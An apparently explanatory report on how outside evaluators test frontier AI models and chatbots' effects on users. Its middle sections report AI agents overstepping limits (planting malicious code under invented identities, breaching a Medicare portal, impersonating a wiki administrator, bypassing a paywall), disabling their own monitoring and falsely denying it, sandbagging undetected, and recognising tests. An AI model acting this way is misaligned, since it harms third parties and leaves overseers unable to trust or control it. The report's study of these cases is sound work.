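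Apollo Research decided that it could not properly assess Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ahead of the release on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

Evaluators often test an earlier version than the one the public gets. According to METR (2026), its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot, while the release came on 9 November. Early testing gives a company time to act on the findings, but the model may change before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied both early versions and candidates for the final release, but the model was already in wide use inside OpenAI by the time the outside tests ended, so those tests could not serve as a check before internal use.

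### When the company supplies the evidence

Until recently, tests could often show what a model could not do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

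By September, METR had come to rely mainly on information from the company and on its own knowledge of earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, in which it could see the model's reasoning.

This information can be more useful than another week of prompting. Staff who have worked with a model for months may know about weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But unless METR can repeat the measurements or inspect the records behind them, it has to trust the company to report them accurately and not omit unfavorable ones. Charnock and colleagues describe an even more limited disclosure, in which OpenAI only attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The 2020 researchers had a similar problem with Meta's data, although they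 could at least watch the company's staff run the analysis.

### Britain's testers lose access

AISI once had some of the deepest known access. By September 2025, Anthropic had given government researchers several versions of its systems, details of how the safeguards worked, and data from the filters, so they could look for ways round the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues count this kind of access as part of AL2. AISI could also run tests with safeguards off. In a set of 122 hacking tests in 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. An agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and AISI said the set-up did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls.

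A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that this worried British officials. The reason for the decision is not public.

The next gap had a different cause and involved three models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. American companies could then share unreleased models with AISI again, but nothing in the report suggests that they had to.

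### Who may publish, and after whose review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One requires evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on their work. It also treats an unreleased model's outputs, and anything evaluators produce by using the model, as confidential. Another excerpt exempts results from publicly released versions. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test on the public product and publish freely. But the public product has its safeguards on, so the repeated test may not reproduce what the evaluator found when the safeguards were off.

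OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. As written, these terms protect evaluators less than the terms for the 2020 academics, whose papers Meta could not block. How much this matters depends on how OpenAI uses its power, and it has allowed METR and Apollo Research to publish full reports. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

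Under Anthropic's terms for the recent Mythos models, METR wrote a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't see what changed between the draft and the final text, but METR could have refused to approve a version it thought misleading.

Practice varies more among other developers. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the outside testers' findings and wrote the reports. xAI lets evaluators publish after a company review. Z.ai says evaluators can publish without its approval once the model is released.

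Payment also varies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. METR's agreement with Anthropic was unpaid. Paid evaluators may still reach unwelcome conclusions, but both paid and unpaid evaluators need the company's goodwill to be invited again.

### What developers want from outside testing

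The leading developers set out their view through an industry body in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It gives outside assessments three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
- Robustness means testing the model by different methods, including attempts to break its safeguards.
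- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Outside evaluators can check a company's safety claims most directly by trying to confirm its results. A reviewer might ask, for example, whether a test meant to detect bioweapon skills measures only general knowledge of microbiology. But reviewing the method on paper won't reveal mistakes in how the company ran the test. To find those, evaluators have to rerun it with nearly the same model and full details of the original procedure, which they rarely get.

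OpenAI argues that having outsiders review a developer's tests is sometimes more useful than having them run new ones. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to criticise its methods and results instead. It changed the procedure in response, and published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

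The Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. In 2024, AISI judged the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. Both positions leave the release decision with the developer, which can invite outsiders to supply evidence without agreeing to let them stop a release.

### The case for deeper access

Evaluators argue that the access they get is falling behind the models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. (By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, most of this is black-box or grey-box access.) The main reason given is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, sometimes without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

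Later evidence supports the worry about relying on written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Evaluators who can read Astra's reasoning therefore learn less from it than they would have from its predecessor's.

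Apollo Research also proposes that when a company relies on some form of access for its own evaluations, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, Anthropic's staff have suppressed the internal signals by which two Claude models represented being in a test, and some forms of bad behaviour increased. Outsiders with black-box access could not have run that experiment or checked it. Apollo's standard is more practical than asking for full access, because the company has already built the tools.

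Evaluators have an interest in getting more access. The evidence that white-box methods find more comes mostly from open models, and the methods may work less well on the largest closed models. Outsiders can only find out by trying them there. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. Even AL3 would not have fully solved METR's problem with Mythos 5, because METR also needed harder tasks, which take time to build.

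## What can those evaluators establish about a model in use?

An evaluator who sees a model do something dangerous even once knows that it can. It is much harder to establish that a model won't do something, how often it does, or how it behaves after release. The most detailed outside study of models in use is METR's investigation of whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published report, so readers can't check much of this themselves.

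### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published it as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

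*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also had data on staff numbers and how much employees used AI.

Anthropic could still decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that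 a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which put public and internal models on the same timeline.

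Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how METR turns test results into a scale. If one model solves 50% of a benchmark and the next solves 60%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are. Other reasonable choices, including different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

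When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also had evidence it could not publish, and most of the team settled on about two, though they said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

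METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

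In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems inconsistent with a doubling of progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a way to reconcile the two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then

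rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling that rate takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra puts the figure needed today at perhaps 10, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. This supports the staff's answer only weakly, because the result depends heavily on how important computing power is assumed to be, and the staff voted with emoji in a chat program.

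### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic left its main conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

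According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld confidential details because they might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. The reason is serious, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress might help others do the same. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that made it look bad, and readers can't tell which it is doing without seeing the evidence.

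Readers can check the part of the argument that rests on the published graph. The day after Cotra's essay appeared, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw the graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The new versions suggested instead that scores jumped when the first Mythos model arrived and then rose about 1.63 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than METR's main estimate.

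METR's access to unreleased models gave outsiders much stronger evidence that the acceleration had lasted. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain.

Readers can't check why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding either, because the analysis behind it is missing from the public report.

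Meta refused to give its academic partners details of its emergency changes in 2020, so the partners could not account for those changes. METR did consider the hidden evidence, which makes its judgement more valuable than a guess from public data. How much more valuable depends on how far one trusts METR. It said openly that it could lose access if it criticised the redactions, and that risk gave it an incentive to be lenient.

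### Correcting the August report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as the company's view.

METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

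A difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra describes the threshold as crossed when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

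The public statement was not false, since the central estimate was below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain it was. Only a reader of both versions could have noticed the omission. METR's own evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold either. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. METR also used average progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may be slower than the "fastest sustained rate" in the policy.

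On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in an amended S-1, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. It had already written in an earlier filing that it might soon do so, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

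In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also judged the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's argument even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

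### How many clean trials would be enough?

METR's February judgement rested partly on something not having happened. Safety tests often depend on the same kind of evidence.

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each trial is an independent sample of those tasks. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

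*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in 10 million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

If each trial takes an AI agent two hours, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 hours. A tester with ten days could do this by running 25 copies of the agent day and night. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1 million would take 25,000 copies.

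Reviewers also have to recognise each failure, which is harder when trials run for hours and produce long records. If they miss half the failures, the tester needs about twice as many apparently clean trials to support the same upper limit on the failure rate.

Even 3 million trials would prove little if they were all alike. An agent might behave well on every task in the test but badly when it encounters a locked website, which the test did not include. The calculation is valid only for the mix of tasks the tester sampled, and nobody knows before release exactly what users will ask for.

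Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. If a test makes a failure 100 times as likely as it is in ordinary use, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out an ordinary rate of 1 in 100,000. But testers need records of ordinary use to know that the factor is 100. The unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests proved that such actions were possible, but did not show how often they would happen in customers' work.

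### When a model suspects a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

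In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it considered this possibility, and only 4% of the trials would be informative. A tester with 3,000 clean trials would in effect have 120, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 2.5% but not one of 0.1%.

The real loss is probably smaller. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without changing its behaviour. The 96% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If a model suspects a test equally often when it works for customers, the suspicion may make it behave better there too, and the test results would still apply. The results are less reliable if the model can tell tests from real use.

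Testers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use by comparing records of that use with what the model did in similar tests. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews and staffing figures, which don't depend on how a model behaves in a test, but its benchmark scores are more likely to be affected by such a difference.

### How quickly results go out of date

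METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Opus 4.6 had solved so much of the test that the test could barely measure it, and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, METR was using new, harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

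METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Careful reviews take longer than three weeks. METR's review of the August risk report appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed. At twice the old rate of progress, models improve as much in 113 days as they used to in about seven months.

The product around a model can also change or fail while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed. After finding it, the company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. A test before release might have shown that the filters worked when properly set up, but somebody had to check the product itself to learn that they were not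 protecting it as intended.

### What only real use revealed

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Agents also got into systems outside the company, including a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of that breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

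In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They impersonated one of its administrators, using an account name that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public in September.

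Other companies have had similar incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to.

Tests before release could probably have found the general tendency behind these problems. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented identities to get its code accepted, much as the agents on the wiki impersonated an administrator. One of the incidents OpenAI reported, a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, took place during an evaluation. A tester who saw an agent get round one barrier would have good reason to expect it to try others.

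Tests are much less likely to have predicted the particular events. Few testers would have thought of an old wiki as a place for agents to exchange messages, and a test sealed off from the internet would not have included such a wiki. Testers can make a test more realistic by giving the agent internet access, but then the agent can harm people outside the test. They can build an imitation of a government portal instead, but the model may recognise that it is fake.

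The failures may also have been too rare for outside tests to find. Suppose OpenAI's agents carried out 100 million tasks (an invented figure) over the period in which the 19 cases arose. The failure rate would be about 1 in 5 million, and evaluators would need about 16 million trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high. The true rate could be higher, because the 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish. Without the number of tasks and some idea of how many failures went unnoticed, outsiders can't use the list to work out how often agents misbehave or whether newer models misbehave less.

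The Medicare and wiki cases also weaken the argument that if nobody has reported a problem, there hasn't been one. An outsider who relied on public reports would have taken about three months to learn of the breach of a government system. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence about a model that has been in use for a year than about one released last month.

The company's own records can also have gaps. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities,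 METR reported that month. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.

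## What can outsiders learn about how chatbots affect their users?

Researchers now study chatbots with most of the methods they used on social media feeds, including company records, surveys, randomised trials and paying people to take a break. In the most direct test so far, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Several studies have found that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than others, but this is a correlation, and the loneliness may have come first.

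### Three million conversations that nobody read

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and its users' emotional lives. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), drew on OpenAI's own records. It used a language model to check more than 3 million real conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

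The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day. Power users showed each sign more often than the random sample. But even among some 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the signs rarely or never. A small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

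Automated sorting can badly miscount anything rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations show real dependence on the chatbot, and the software correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 189 conversations, 99 of them by mistake. OpenAI checked its software against a small set of examples and published the instructions it gave the model. Outsiders can try those instructions on other conversations, but they can't check OpenAI's counts without seeing the original conversations.

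A survey provides some evidence that the software detected something real. OpenAI also surveyed users, and 4,076 replied. The minority who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to show more of the signs in their conversations, though that comparison covers only about 400 people.

### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

The other study was a randomised trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The researchers gave participants a ChatGPT account and paid them $100 to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and complete the surveys. Each person was assigned one of three versions: text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging one. Each was also assigned a daily task, which was to discuss personal subjects, such as a treasured memory, to discuss practical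 ones, such as budgeting, or to talk with no set topic. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, how much people socialised with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. In their revised paper, they report that the assigned chatbot versions and tasks had no significant effect on these outcomes.

This null result rules out only fairly large differences. About 327 people used each version, so a simple comparison of two versions had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make somewhat smaller effects detectable, but the trial would probably still have missed an effect as small as those in the Facebook deactivation studies.

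Phang and colleagues had earlier summarised the trial differently, reporting that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration". That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the version a person gets can affect how long they use it. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking longer, then voice and text users who talked for the same length of time will differ in how lonely they were at the start. The heaviest tenth of users did come most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic.

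The trial's best-known finding, also based on time spent, is that people who used the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. This does not show that heavier use caused these changes, because people chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily five minutes. Someone whose partner had just moved out, for example, may have talked to the chatbot more and seen fewer people.

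Even the direction of such patterns can mislead. People who socialised little at the start used the chatbot slightly more, and people who used it more came to socialise less. The least sociable people nevertheless became more sociable on average, although these two patterns together would suggest the opposite. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a survey during an unusually solitary week will probably report a more sociable one later, whatever they do in between.

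| Finding in the two studies | Source of the comparison | Evidence of cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant differences between versions or tasks | Random assignment | Yes, but small effects could be missed |
| Heavier users finished lonelier and less sociable | People's own choice of how much to use | No |
| Participants as a whole were less lonely but socialised less after four weeks | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot | No |
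| In ordinary use, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text | People's own choice of voice or text | No |

The last of these findings shows what the trial added. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice makes conversations more emotional. OpenAI's records alone suggest that it does, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

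The trial had other weaknesses. Only 981 of 2,539 recruits completed it, and if more people dropped out of one version than another, the remaining groups may not have been alike. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they could not see any change during that week. Participants could not choose the chatbot's voice, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so people who seek out a chatbot for comfort may react quite differently.

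### What usage logs leave out

AI companies also publish broader studies of what people use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations by the company's own economists and David Deming of Harvard. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

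Anthropic has published similar analyses of Claude, including one of how people use it for support, advice and companionship. Social uses are a small fraction of the total there too.

These are probably the best available descriptions of ordinary use, since nobody outside the companies has a comparable sample. They don't measure how users feel or who users spend time with, so they can't show how chatbots affect them. Each also covers only one company's product, so a person who moved from ChatGPT to a companion app would look in OpenAI's records like someone who had stopped using chatbots.

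Outsiders also can't tell from the 1.9% what share of users discuss relationships, because it is a share of messages. It could come from many users who occasionally mention a relationship, or from a few who discuss little else. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users, so even 1% of them would be 7 million people.

Outsiders can partly check such figures by asking users for their own records. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a team led from Stanford collected conversation histories from ChatGPT users in its trial. Relationships and personal reflection came up in 3.2% of the conversations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of messages rather than conversations, and everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. But in both cases the share is small.

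Donated records have an advantage over the company's because researchers can link them to surveys of the same people. The records can also reveal mistakes in what people report. Two weeks after the trial, people who had taken the long break said they were using AI much less than the comparison group. Among the 326 who shared their usage data, the difference was small and not significant. But people choose whether to share their records, and those with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing.

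### Two weeks without AI

The Stanford-led team adapted the design of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram deactivation study. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or 14 days. Most participants used AI for practical purposes rather than for company. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

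Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that took the long break. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People in that group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 SD, and more social support. The team detected no change in working time or emotional state, but the trial would probably have missed an improvement in mood as small as the 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook.

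Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. About 8% of comments on social life mentioned turning to people like this, while 42% reported little or no change. Chatbots may therefore make some people lonelier by answering questions that would have started a conversation. This explanation fits the results, but the team's statistical test of it was exploratory.

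The main result is far from certain. If the break made no difference, a result at least this large would have a 2.8% probability of arising by chance, and a simple correction for testing two outcomes, which the team had registered as separate hypotheses, would raise that to 5.6%. The team had planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. The groups also dropped out at different rates, with 86% of people on the long break completing the last survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the comparison group. If contented people in the comparison group were more likely to drop out, those who stayed would be lonelier than the group as a whole. The team adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but it could adjust only for traits it had recorded.

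But the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, at 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

The trial also helps interpret the correlation between heavy use and loneliness. If each extra hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The team found no sign that they did. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. Participants reported their own use, and two weeks is a short time, so this is only modest evidence against a harmful effect of heavy use.

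### Giving people a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants talked to a companion chatbot for a week while a control group did not. Those who sent more messages became less lonely, the opposite of the pattern in the OpenAI–MIT trial. In both studies people chose how much to write, so neither pattern establishes the effect of heavier use.

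*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days. Afterwards, 14 of 65 people (22%) kept talking to the chatbot, while 40 of 65 (62%) kept playing the games. Six of those 14 were still using the chatbot when they answered the follow-up survey. This is good evidence that a companion chatbot does not quickly hook the average person who is told to try one, but poor evidence about people who look for one themselves.

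A chatbot built for a particular purpose may also affect users differently from a general one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, found that students given an AI mental-health tool improved on some measures of positive mood, such as calm. This gives some reason to think such a tool can help, but it isn't evidence that a general chatbot like ChatGPT does.

Most of the evidence on people who already have an AI companion comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice and linked greater involvement to less in-person contact and lower well-being. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Surveying people twice helps establish what changed first, but the link is still only a correlation.

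### Why chatbots are harder to study than feeds

Chatbot conversations are private, and each answer depends on what the user has written. Researchers can use a browser extension to record a social media feed, which is made of posts that other people also see. To record a chat, they have to collect the user's own messages, which may describe a divorce or an illness. They can use scripted accounts to test how a chatbot answers a given message, but not to learn what real users tell it over several months.

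Researchers studying chatbots also have to choose what to compare them with. On Facebook or X, they could compare the algorithmic feed with a chronological feed that the company already offered. Chatbots have no equivalent setting, and the alternatives in studies so far have been no AI at all, word games, and a different manner of speaking. Each comparison measures a different effect. A chatbot could be better for someone than an evening alone and worse than an evening with friends, so trials using those two comparisons would reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Phang and colleagues say they would include a group without AI if they ran their study again.

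Someone who stops using ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini, so the Stanford-led team blocked 36 services. But its browser extension worked only in Chrome and checked only ChatGPT accounts. If a participant used Gemini on a phone, the team would know only if the participant said so.

Outages and bans let researchers study what happens when people lose access to a chatbot, without recruiting volunteers. But an outage usually lasts only hours, so it can show whether people ask a colleague instead, though not much about loneliness. A national ban could last longer, but some people would get around it or switch to a product it did not cover. So far, neither has produced evidence on well-being comparable to the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges.

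Harm may also be concentrated in a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of its users lonelier by 1 SD and does not affect the rest. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and a simple trial would need about 314,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers could recruit from that 1% alone, they would need about 32 people. Heavy users are a sensible group in which to start looking for vulnerable people, though they are not necessarily the vulnerable ones. OpenAI can identify its heaviest users from its records and invite them to a study, while outsiders have to screen thousands of people to find them.

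### How little of the research can show cause

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a recent Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which is large enough to describe young people's use of AI in some detail. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

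Research on learning should be easier, since a school can decide which pupils get a tool and then test them. Yet only 52 of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in a Stanford collection, or about 3%, could test cause and effect, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). That is up from 20 in the previous edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), in March. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, where the earlier edition had found none.

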